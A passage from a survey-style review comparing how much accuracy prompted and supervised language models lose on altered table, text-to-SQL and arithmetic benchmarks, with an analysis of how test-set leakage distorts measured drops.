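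TableFormer's design made it robust to reordered tables. It retained 97.0% of its correct answers when the rows were reordered and 99.1% when the columns were, compared with 90.2% and 93.3% for GPT-3. The models ranked the same way on WikiSQL. Some of GPT-3's loss may have come from random sampling rather than the shuffling, but a supervised model can clearly be very robust to a change that its designers anticipated. The design helped little with other changes. TableFormer retained 76.9% on abbreviated column names, compared with 76.1% for the original TAPAS, and TAPAS did better on reworded sentences.

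Extra training data helped against a wider range of changes. Zhao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, to produce altered training examples, and used a simple program for the shuffling. They then trained TAPAS and TAPEX on both the original and altered examples. TAPEX's accuracy rose on all ten altered sets, for instance from 49.5% to 52.9% on reworded sentences. However, its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 57.3% to 55.3%. The training examples had the same kinds of change as the test, so the gains might not extend to other kinds.

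### Turning a question into a database query

The models in ROBUT answer from the table directly. Text-to-SQL systems, or parsers, instead translate the question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases, and the database then produces the answer. For "How many dog pets are raised by female students?", the query has to count the records that meet the condition

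`student.sex = 'F' AND pet.pettype = 'dog'`

The parser gets the question and the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. It has to work out that "female" refers to the column `sex` and "dog" to the column `pettype`. This step is called schema linking.

Most of the research uses Spider, a collection with 8,659 training questions about 146 databases and 1,034 development questions about 20 others. Researchers report results on the development questions because the official test set was not public. The development databases do not appear in the training set, but the questions about them are written in a similar style. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that most Spider questions explicitly name the relevant tables and columns. A parser can therefore answer many of them by matching words in the question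 to words in the schema. Real users, who often have never seen the schema, may not use those words.

There are two common ways to score a query. *Exact match* compares its parts with those of a reference query and ignores values such as names and numbers. *Execution accuracy* runs both queries and checks whether they return the same result. Prompted models tend to do badly on exact match because they write correct queries in a different style, so only execution accuracy gives a reasonable comparison with supervised parsers.

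### Synonyms and supervised parsers

Gan and colleagues created Spider-Syn to test schema linking. Four graduate students replaced words that refer to tables, columns or stored values with common synonyms, so "country" might become "nation" and "dog" might become "puppy". They chose synonyms to suit the subject of each database and did not try to fool any particular model. They kept the most standard column words, such as "name" and "age". Of the 1,034 development questions, 161 stayed the same.

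All four supervised parsers that Gan and colleagues tested lost more than 20 points in exact-match accuracy. RAT-SQL, which uses special attention between the question and the schema, fell from 62.7% to 33.6%, and a version with BERT fell from 69.7% to 48.2%. The losses were concentrated where one would expect if schema linking had failed. For RAT-SQL with BERT, the score for choosing which columns to return fell from 0.910 to 0.699, while the score for joining conditions with "and" or "or" barely changed.

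Later supervised parsers lost much less accuracy. In *Towards Generalizable and Robust Text-to-SQL Parsing*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three sizes of T5, a general text model, to write queries as ordinary text. They also trained their own version, TKK, first on the separate parts of a query and then on whole queries. The table combines their exact-match results with those of Gan and colleagues.

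| Supervised parser | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 21.5 |
| T5-Base | 56.8 | 40.8 | 16.0 |
| T5-Large | 66.8 | 53.1 | 13.7 |
| T5-3B | 71.6 | 59.4 | 12.2 |
| TKK-3B | 74.2 | 63.0 | 11.2 |

T5-Large did worse than RAT-SQL with BERT on the original questions but better on the altered ones. Neither model was prompted, so prompting does not explain this reversal. Gao and colleagues suggest that parsers designed specially for Spider tend to overfit to it, which would explain why a general model did better on the altered questions. Larger T5 models were also more robust than smaller ones.

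Which of the two parsers loses less accuracy also depends on the metric. Execution accuracy fell by only 9.2 points for T5-3B, from 74.5% to 65.3%, and by 10.2 points for TKK-3B, reversing their order.

The fix for synonyms can be simple. Gan and colleagues gave RAT-SQL with BERT a list of alternative names for each table and column, and replaced the official name with an alternative whenever the alternative appeared in the question. Without further training, the model's accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6%. The list contained the same synonyms as the test, so this is a best case. With a list generated automatically from word vectors, accuracy was 56.0%.

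### ChatGPT on altered Spider questions

In early 2023, Liu, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT, a strong prompted model, on the same questions in *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability* (2023). They gave it the schema, the question and a short instruction, with no demonstrations, and compared it with three supervised parsers based on large T5-type models. PICARD blocks T5-3B from writing any token that would make the query invalid, and RASAT adds attention that takes account of the schema. RESDSQL, the most accurate of the three, ranks the tables and columns by relevance, drafts the query's outline, and then fills in the names.

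Besides Spider-Syn, they used four other altered sets:

- Spider-Realistic has 508 development questions from which researchers removed explicit mentions of column names.
- Spider-DK has 535 questions, covering 10 databases, that require knowledge about the subject.
- ADVETA (RPL) keeps the questions but replaces column names in the database with misleading alternatives.
- ADVETA (ADD) adds new columns that could distract the parser.

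Liu and colleagues report how far ChatGPT was behind the best parser on each set. That gap doesn't show how much accuracy ChatGPT lost, so the table gives each system's execution accuracy, followed in brackets by its drop from Spider, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | PICARD | RASAT | RESDSQL | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 79.3 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 70.1 |
| Spider-Syn | 69.8 (9.5) | 70.7 (9.8) | 76.9 (7.2) | 58.6 (11.5) |
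| Spider-Realistic | 71.4 (7.9) | 71.9 (8.6) | 81.9 (2.2) | 63.4 (6.7) |
| Spider-DK | 62.5 (16.8) | 63.9 (16.6) | 66.0 (18.1) | 62.6 (7.5) |
| ADVETA (RPL) | 50.6 (28.7) | 51.5 (29.0) | 54.4 (29.7) | 58.5 (11.6) |
| ADVETA (ADD) | 69.4 (9.9) | 70.7 (9.8) | 71.9 (12.2) | 68.1 (2.0) |

ChatGPT lost 11.5 points on Spider-Syn, more than any of the supervised parsers. RESDSQL lost 7.2 points, and the gap between the two drops is about 44 of the 1,034 questions. The gap is wider in relative terms, at 16% against 9%. This is fairly clear evidence of a prompted model being less robust, since all four systems answered versions of the same questions and nobody chose the synonyms to fool any of them.

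On ADVETA (RPL), which changes column names, the supervised parsers' scores each fell by nearly 30 points and ChatGPT's fell by less than 12, leaving ChatGPT 4.1 points ahead of RESDSQL. Liu and colleagues suggest that the new names were too different from those the supervised parsers had seen in training. On ADVETA (ADD) and Spider-DK, ChatGPT's score fell much less than RESDSQL's, but it still answered fewer questions correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute its Spider-DK result to knowledge from pre-training.

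The drops on Spider-DK and Spider-Realistic are less reliable because these sets use only some of the development questions, which may be easier or harder than average. A different mix of questions probably explains why ChatGPT scored 76.6% on Spider-CG (SUB), another set in the study, 6.5 points higher than on Spider. Spider-CG (SUB) swaps parts of questions to make new combinations, which can hardly have made them easier to understand.

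Liu and colleagues' figures support the claim that ChatGPT was robust to changes in the database and to questions that needed outside knowledge. They conclude more broadly that ChatGPT is strongly robust, but they accept that existing parsers already cope well with Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic.

### Seventeen changes in Dr.Spider

*DR.SPIDER* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this difference in more detail with about 15,000 altered examples, each paired with its original and grouped into 17 sets.

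Three sets change the database by replacing column names with synonyms or abbreviations, or by storing the same information in another form, such as birth year instead of age. Nine reword the question. For example, "Show the name of teachers aged either 32 or 33" becomes "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33", which no longer mentions the `name` column. The last five make small edits to the question that change its meaning and the correct query. One edit changes "3 youngest winners" to "8 youngest winners". PICARD produced a correct query for the first version, but its query for the second looked for winners aged 8.

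To get natural rewordings, Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rephrase 100 questions without seeing the full database. Only 270 of the 500 rewordings kept the original meaning. The researchers sorted these into nine types and used them as examples for OPT, an open model similar to GPT-3, which wrote many more. An automatic filter and three people who knew SQL then removed the bad ones. No one selected questions because a parser got them wrong, so this is a more neutral test than the rewordings in ROBUT.

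Most of the paper is about supervised parsers, but an appendix compares PICARD with a prompted Codex that was not fine-tuned on Spider. The table gives execution accuracy before and after the change, with retained accuracy in brackets. Where a row covers several sets, the figures are averages that weight each set equally.

| Change | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Database, 3 sets** | 78.9 → 55.0 (69.0) | 72.6 → 60.7 (80.0) |
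| Column names: synonyms | 73.0 → 56.5 (74.6) | 68.9 → 62.0 (84.6) |
| Column names: abbreviations | 74.9 → 64.7 (83.0) | 70.2 → 68.6 (92.8) |
| Data in another form | 88.7 → 43.7 (49.3) | 78.8 → 51.6 (62.5) |
| **Question wording, 9 sets** | 76.0 → 65.0 (82.0) | 75.3 → 60.8 (77.3) |
| Column only implied, as by "which" | 86.9 → 64.9 (73.0) | 80.8 → 51.1 (60.9) |
| Stored value: synonym | 72.5 → 53.0 (69.2) | 72.1 → 59.9 (78.6) |
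| General rewording | 79.6 → 78.3 (96.1) | 76.6 → 69.7 (87.1) |
| **Question and query, 5 sets** | 76.3 → 74.0 (93.3) | 74.6 → 73.1 (91.6) |
| **All 17 sets** | 76.6 → 65.9 (83.0) | 74.6 → 64.4 (81.9) |

Codex was more robust than PICARD to all three database changes and more accurate after them. PICARD retained more correct answers on eight of the nine kinds of rewording. It did worse on synonyms for stored values, such as "US" for a value the database records as "USA", because it tends to match strings. On general rewording, the largest of the nine sets with 2,819 questions, PICARD lost 1.3 points and Codex lost 6.9.

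Overall the two systems look about equally robust, with PICARD slightly ahead at 83.0% retained to Codex's 81.9%. But that ranking depends on having nine sets of rewordings and only three of database changes. If the three groups counted equally, Codex would lead by 83.0% to 81.4%. Neither average is more correct. The results on database changes matter more to someone whose column names change often, while the results on rewordings matter more to someone with a stable database and many different users.

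Chang and colleagues think training data explains the pattern. Codex learned from code on GitHub, where abbreviated column names are common, while PICARD was fine-tuned only on Spider's databases. Comments describing code on GitHub are not written the way people talk, so Codex may have had less practice with indirect questions. Chang and colleagues call this analysis subjective because OpenAI had not published full details of Codex. Contamination could also have raised Codex's scores on the original questions, which had been public since 2018, and made its drops look larger.

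ChatGPT showed the same pattern, losing less than the supervised parsers when ADVETA changed the column names and more when Spider-Syn changed the question. The pattern is more believable because two different prompted models showed it, though both came from OpenAI and both were compared with supervised models built on large T5-type models. ROBUT is the exception, since GPT-3 did very well there on reworded questions. Some of the disagreement may come from ROBUT's use of TaBERT to collect those questions, its weaker supervised models or its different task.

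### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

ChatGPT and Codex were both less accurate than the best supervised parsers on the original questions, which makes their drops harder to interpret. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, nearly closed that gap with GPT-4 and a method called DAIL-SQL. It works as follows:

1. A preliminary model drafts a query for the new question.
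2. The system hides the words specific to each database and looks through Spider's training questions for ones with similar wording.
3. It keeps those whose correct queries resemble the draft.
4. It puts these questions and their queries in the prompt, leaving out their schemas to save space, and GPT-4 writes the final query.

GPT-4 is still a prompted model here, but it draws on the same labelled examples that a supervised parser trains on.

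GPT-4 with DAIL-SQL had an execution accuracy of 83.5% on Spider and 76.0% on Spider-Realistic. The supervised parser RESDSQL scored 84.1% and 81.9% in the ChatGPT study. The two systems were almost level on the original questions, but RESDSQL was ahead by 5.9 points, or about 30 of 508, when the questions left out the column names. This comparison largely avoids the problem of unequal starting scores, but it combines figures from two studies, which may have marked answers slightly differently.

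Demonstrations improved GPT-4's scores on both Spider and Spider-Realistic but did not narrow the gap between them. The gap was 5.8 points without demonstrations (72.3% on Spider and 66.5% on Spider-Realistic) and 7.5 points with them. Demonstrations also brought GPT-4's queries closer to Spider's style. Without them, 72.3% of its Spider queries returned the right result, but only 22.1% exactly matched the reference query. With five demonstrations, given in full with their schemas, 82.4% returned the right result and 71.9% were exact matches.

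Gao and colleagues also tested smaller open models. Averaged over five prompt formats, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell by about 1.5 points from Spider to Spider-Realistic, while that of the 33-billion-parameter version fell by 8.6. The smaller model fell less because it answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly, which left little room to drop.

Fine-tuning made a large difference to the same models. The table shows their execution accuracy on the original Spider questions before and after training on Spider. The demonstrations include full schemas.

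| Model | Demonstrations | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | none | 13.0 | 66.7 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 5 | 30.9 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | none | 20.3 | 67.0 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 5 | 38.8 | 65.0 |

Demonstrations nearly doubled or more than doubled the accuracy of the prompted LLaMA models, but lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to prompts without demonstrations, the only kind used in their training. That would be a loss of robustness to changes in the prompt's format, not to changes in the question or the database.

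On this task, what a prompted model had learned beforehand mattered about as much as whether it was fine-tuned. LLaMA with 33 billion weights scored 42.8% when it was only prompted and 69.1% after fine-tuning. CodeLLaMA, a related model with 34 billion weights and much more training on code, reached 68.5% with no demonstrations and no training on Spider.

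## Varied arithmetic word problems and leaked test questions

Just as a text-to-SQL parser turns a question into a query, a supervised solver of arithmetic word problems turns a short story with numbers in it into an equation such as 8 − 3, which a program then calculates. Researchers can vary these problems easily, because changing a number or name has a known effect on the answer. But the standard collections have been public for years, so a model may have trained on the questions later used to test it. Such leaks can make a drop in accuracy look larger or smaller than it is.

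### Solving problems without the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, trained three supervised solvers on two collections of elementary problems, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218). They kept the training problems complete but deleted the final question from each test problem, leaving only the story. They also built a simplified solver that had no access to word order. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two rows show Graph2Tree, the best of the three solvers.

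| | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree, full problem | 88.7 | 82.2 |
| Graph2Tree, question deleted | 77.7 | 64.4 |
| Simplified solver, no word order | 77.9 | 51.2 |
| Always the most common form of equation | 17.7 | 21.2 |

A solver that loses only 11 points on MAWPS when the question is removed is getting most of its score from patterns in the stories. A person could also guess many of the answers, though, because some stories have one obvious question.

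The simplified solver usually put nearly all its weight on a single word. When John delivered 3 letters at "every" house and there were 8 houses, it correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead gave the total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the word "every" still led it to multiply, and it answered 72 instead of 8. Patel and colleagues claim only that a solver this crude can score well on the two collections, not that the stronger solvers worked this way.

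### One problem and its variations

They then made a harder test called SVAMP. They chose 100 problems from ASDiv-A that need a single operation, and they and their colleagues wrote variations of each by hand. An outside volunteer checked the final 1,000 for grammar and logic. The variations fall into three groups, which this problem about pens illustrates:

| Version | Story and question | Answer |
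|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3 of his. How many has Jack now? | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Different question | The same story, but how many has Mary now? | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Different reasoning | Mary gives Jack 3 of hers. How many has Jack now? | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Different structure | The gift comes first and the starting numbers follow. How many has Jack now? | 8 − 3 = 5 |

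The third group also includes irrelevant facts, such as how many pencils somebody else had.

Graph2Tree, trained on both MAWPS and ASDiv-A, reached 43.8% on SVAMP, and no other solver did better. Problems with changed questions lowered its accuracy most. When Patel and colleagues left out the 462 such problems, its accuracy rose by 13.7 points, which implies that it solved only about 28% of them. It solved 78.3% of the problems with two numbers in the text but 25.4% of those with three. Adding SVAMP problems to the training data, while holding out every variation of the tested originals, raised the best accuracy to about 65%.

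Patel and colleagues did not choose SVAMP's problems based on a particular model's mistakes, so the dataset has no adversary model in the strict sense. But they chose the kinds of variation partly because of what the earlier experiments had shown about supervised solvers. A prompted model that never learned those solvers' shortcuts could do better on the same variations. This biases the dataset less than selecting problems that a particular model got wrong would.

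### Prompted models on SVAMP

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested several large models without fine-tuning them. They wrote eight demonstrations for the prompt and used the same eight problems for SVAMP and ASDiv. In one version, each demonstration contained only a question and its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration also showed the intermediate steps, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent.

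| Prompted model | ASDiv, answer only | ASDiv, with steps | SVAMP, answer only | SVAMP, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion weights | 40.1 | 46.6 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 70.3 | 71.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 74.0 | 80.4 | 69.9 | 76.4 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 23.7 | 25.2 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.7 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 72.1 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 79.0 |

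The best prompted models scored far above Graph2Tree, and most of that lead did not depend on written steps. GPT-3 scored 65.7% when it answered directly, and writing out steps added 3.2 points. The choice of model mattered more than the steps, since the smallest PaLM, given the same eight demonstrations, did much worse than Graph2Tree. Steps helped much more on GSM8K, whose problems are longer, where they raised the largest PaLM's score from 17.9% to 56.9%.

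Wei and colleagues also list the best fine-tuned results they knew of, 75.3% on ASDiv and 57.4% on SVAMP. These results come from different systems, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much any one model's accuracy drops. The largest PaLM was slightly behind the fine-tuned result on ASDiv and more than 20 points ahead on SVAMP, which seems to clearly favor prompting on varied problems.

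### CANTOR against PaLM

A small supervised model can still beat a much larger prompted one. Shao, Huang and Huang (2022), in *Chaining Simultaneous Thoughts for Numerical Reasoning*, built a solver called CANTOR on top of RoBERTa. Suppose a school has 542 boys and 387 girls, then 290 boys and 50 girls join, and the question is how many more boys than girls there are. CANTOR handles it as follows:

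1. RoBERTa reads the problem and computes a vector for each number in it.
2. A small added network fills 60 slots at once. Each slot holds one possible step, with an operation such as addition and two inputs. An input can be a number from the problem, a stored constant or the result of an earlier slot.
3. The network picks the slot whose result should be the final answer.
4. A program follows the links back from that slot and calculates (542 + 290) − (387 + 50) = 395. It ignores the slots that play no part.

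CANTOR solved 49.6% of SVAMP with the smaller RoBERTa and 55.4% with the larger one. PaLM with 62 billion weights solved 46.7% when it wrote out its steps. Shao and colleagues describe the smaller CANTOR as 392 times smaller than PaLM. They list it at 125 million weights, which would make it 496 times smaller, so the 392 figure may also include the added network.

The smaller CANTOR's lead of 2.9 points is weak evidence. With 1,000 problems, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points if they are treated as independent samples. This PaLM also did slightly better, at 48.2%, when it answered without steps. The larger CANTOR led by at least 7 points, which chance is unlikely to explain, but it scored well below prompted GPT-3 and the largest PaLM.

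Another supervised solver improved on Graph2Tree with the same two training collections. *MMTM* (Faldu, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) trained a small model on each equation written in three different orders and reported 52.3% on SVAMP. Some of the gap in 2021 therefore came from the design of the solvers rather than from supervision itself.

Shao and colleagues say their comparison of CANTOR with PaLM is not direct. CANTOR trained on 3,138 examples from MAWPS and ASDiv-A, each with its correct equation, while PaLM had eight demonstrations. A program also did CANTOR's arithmetic, while PaLM did its own. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to solve the equations in LaMDA's written steps, LaMDA's SVAMP score rose from 37.5% to 42.1%. They don't report a calculator score for the version of PaLM that CANTOR beat, but a similar gain would have put that version ahead of the smaller CANTOR model.

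SVAMP's 100 original problems came from ASDiv-A, so CANTOR's training data included them and their solutions. This could help when a variation resembles another training problem, or hurt if the model repeats the equation it learned for the original story. CANTOR's results partly fit the second possibility. It solved 30.3% of the problems with a changed question and 53.4% of those with changed reasoning. It solved 53.8% of the problems whose form of equation had appeared in training but only 16.9% of the others.

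### No true drop on either side

Measuring the drop requires a model's accuracy on both the 100 original problems and their variations. A supervised solver trained on the originals would probably get nearly all of them right, so its score on them would reveal little about its ability. Graph2Tree's 82.2% on ASDiv-A avoids this problem because Patel and colleagues tested it only on problems held out of training, but that figure covers all 1,218 problems in the collection, not just the 100 originals. The 38.4-point gap between it and Graph2Tree's 43.8% on the variations therefore compares two different collections and doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when a fixed set of problems is varied.

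The evidence on prompted models has the same gap. Wei and colleagues report a score for ASDiv as a whole, which contains more kinds of problem than ASDiv-A. Codex with written steps scored 4.0 points lower on SVAMP than on ASDiv, the middle-sized PaLM scored 15.2 points lower, and the largest PaLM scored 5.1 points higher. Varying a problem in these ways shouldn't make it easier, so the largest PaLM's higher score must come from some other difference between the collections.

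Every original problem needs one operation, but about a quarter of the SVAMP problems need two. Graph2Tree solved 51.9% of the one-operation SVAMP problems and 17.8% of the two-operation ones. Part of any drop in accuracy from the originals to SVAMP would therefore come from the extra operation rather than from shortcuts that stopped working.

A fair experiment would remove the 100 originals from the supervised solver's training data, test both kinds of model on the originals and the variations, let both use a calculator, and report one-step variations separately. Until someone does this, SVAMP supports the claim that the strongest prompted models of 2022 solved more varied problems than the supervised solvers of the time, but it doesn't show which kind lost less accuracy on the variations.

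### Irrelevant sentences

Later studies tested prompted models on variations of GSM8K, which has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem just before the question. For example, a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire also mentions how old Claire's father was twenty years ago. The added sentences varied in topic, in whether they named someone connected with the story, and in the size of their numbers. The study generated 58,052 problems from 100 originals and tested models on a sample of 4,000.

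With one example showing written steps in the prompt, code-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on versions with an added sentence. With a prompt that first splits the problem into smaller questions, it fell from 94.0% to 77.5%. Text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.4% with written steps. Code-davinci-002 with written steps solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 original problems.

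The drops are probably too large, because Shi and colleagues kept an original problem only if at least one of their prompting methods had solved it. The same prompt scored 95.0% on these originals but 60.3% on an ordinary sample of GSM8K. The selected problems must include some that the model solves in some wordings and misses in others. Even a harmless change to such a problem would turn some right answers into wrong ones. This selection raises the score on the originals, whereas adversarial filtering lowers the score on the altered set.

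Comparisons within the altered set avoid this problem, and they do show that irrelevant sentences distract the model. Code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was on another topic and 63.1% when it was on the same topic. Telling the model in the prompt that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. A demonstration that contained an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8%. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, accuracy was 88.1%, so many of the errors varied between samples and did not come from a consistent misreading.

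### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates whose names and numbers a program can replace. They generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 problems. They also made versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models with eight ordinary GSM8K demonstrations. The table gives the percent accuracy of six of them. The o1 models are OpenAI systems that reason at length before they answer.

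| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and the strongest models lost little from either. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models did noticeably better on the original questions than on the typical set of new versions. They suggest that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data.

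The strength of this evidence depends on the statistical test. Phi-3-mini's score dropped by 4.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated its 85.0% on the original questions as exact and compared it with the average of the 50 new scores. The standard error of that average is 0.4 points, so the drop looks far too large to be chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the 85.0% is also an estimate, based on 100 questions. Its standard error is about 3.6 points, which puts the drop well within the range of chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in a later version of their paper that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

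The original questions can also be treated as a fifty-first set. If they were no different from the new versions, a model's score on them should be similar to its scores on the other 50 sets. Phi-3-mini's scores on those 50 had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so its score on the originals was about 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is fairly high but not rare. Gemma2-9b-it's was 2.6 standard deviations above average, which is harder to attribute to chance. The agreement between 21 models is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the computer-made versions, nearly every model would show a drop without any leak.

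The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which would remain under any choice of test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Some other clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. A person might also wonder whether to count the donated food, because school problems rarely mention a fact for no reason. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults worse at solving problems. Testing people on the same clauses would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

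Mirzadeh and colleagues also note that newer models lost more from these clauses than older ones. This is largely because the older models already scored low and had less room to fall. An early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, for example, fell only from 8.2% to 4.1%.

Demonstrations helped on GSM-IC, but eight solved versions of the same problem made almost no difference to the main models tested on GSM-NoOp. Some weaker models did improve a good deal. The clauses in GSM-NoOp were more misleading than those in GSM-IC, and the two studies tested different models.

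### Newly written and altered hard problems

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K instead of altering the existing ones. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the original on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved the problems. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. The team initially withheld the problems to keep them out of training data, so other researchers could not check them.

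For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, in two ways. The original method of solution still works on the simple version, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard version. On the hard version, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Huang and colleagues found cases where a model applied the familiar method without checking that it still worked. But the hard versions often need more advanced mathematics than the originals, so the drop reflects both this error and the greater difficulty, which makes the simple versions the better test of robustness.

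Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of linked quantities, which let them control exactly how much irrelevant material each problem contained. The irrelevant material led models to choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy on both similar and out-of-distribution problems.

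That last result suggests that supervised training can make a model more robust if the training data include the right kind of difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues were more pessimistic about fine-tuning, but their experiment tested whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones. After they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, it got slightly better at problems of that kind and worse at those with two extra conditions.

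These studies mostly compare prompted models with one another. None of them compares the accuracy drop of a prompted model with that of a matched model fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH, so they don't show which approach holds up better. Some of the models may also have trained on GSM8K's training problems, which would make them supervised on that test.

### How leaks change a drop

Contamination can enlarge or shrink the drop in accuracy between original and altered problems. Suppose a test has 1,000 original problems and an altered version of each. Without leaks, a prompted model would solve 70% of the originals and 62% of the altered versions. Now suppose that 40% of one or both sets appeared in the model's training data with the answers, and that it solves every leaked problem.

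| What leaked | Originals (%) | Altered (%) | Measured drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 62.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% of the originals | 82.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 |
| 40% of both sets | 82.0 | 77.2 | 4.8 |
| 40% of the altered versions | 70.0 | 77.2 | −7.2 |

In the second row, the model has memorized 400 answers and solves 70% of the other 600 problems, for a total of 820 correct answers. Its ability hasn't changed, but its drop has grown from 8 points to 20. If a supervised model without leaks lost 12 points on the same test, the prompted model would wrongly look less robust. If both sets had leaked, the prompted model's advantage would look larger than it is.

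In general, let A_o and A_p be the accuracies without leaks, *f* the leaked share of the originals and *g* the leaked share of the altered versions. If the leaked problems are a random sample, then

measured drop = [A_o + f(1 − A_o)] − [A_p + g(1 − A_p)]

When *f* and *g* are equal, this becomes (1 − f)(A_o − A_p), so the drop shrinks in proportion to the leak. Real models memorise only some leaked problems, which makes the effect smaller. The formula also omits the harm a leaked original can do when the numbers are changed. A model that has memorised the answer 5 may give it again, in which case the leak causes a real fall in accuracy on the altered version.

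Leaked test questions in pre-training data could affect only some of the models' results on SVAMP. RoBERTa appeared in 2019, before ASDiv and SVAMP, so its pre-training text can't have included either. PaLM and the GPT-3 versions that Wei and colleagues tested came later, so their pre-training text could have included both, though this is unconfirmed.

### Finding a leak

Leaks of the original questions are easier to test for. Researchers can write new problems of the same difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check whether the model does worse on them. A lower score suggests a leak, though it could also mean that the developer trained the model on many problems in the same style, or that the new problems are harder than intended.

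A second kind of evidence is the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of the test, which is unusually high for problems it has memorised. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave GSM8K's wording a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. The relationship was moderate, so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap. When the training data are public, researchers can also search them for the test questions, but a search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations.

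A leak of the altered set is harder to notice, because a small drop in score looks like a sign that the model handles altered questions well. The most useful check is to make another altered set by the same rules and keep it private. Templates like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues make this easy, since a program can draw new numbers for every test. If a model scores 77% on the published versions and 62% on new ones, the published ones have probably leaked. New numbers won't expose a model that has memorised the method for each template, so some of the problems should come from new templates.

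If drops shrink suddenly in models trained after an altered set came out, but stay the same on private versions, a leak is more likely than real progress. If they shrink on both, the newer models have probably become more robust.

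## Why prompting may lose less accuracy

In many of the comparisons from 2022 and 2023, prompted models lost less accuracy than supervised ones. Researchers have offered four explanations. Training on a task may teach a model shortcuts. The new output layer that many supervised models receive may damage what they learned in pre-training. Demonstrations may show a model what the task is without teaching it a dataset's quirks. Finally, the difference may have little to do with prompting, because the prompted models were far larger and had more pre-training.

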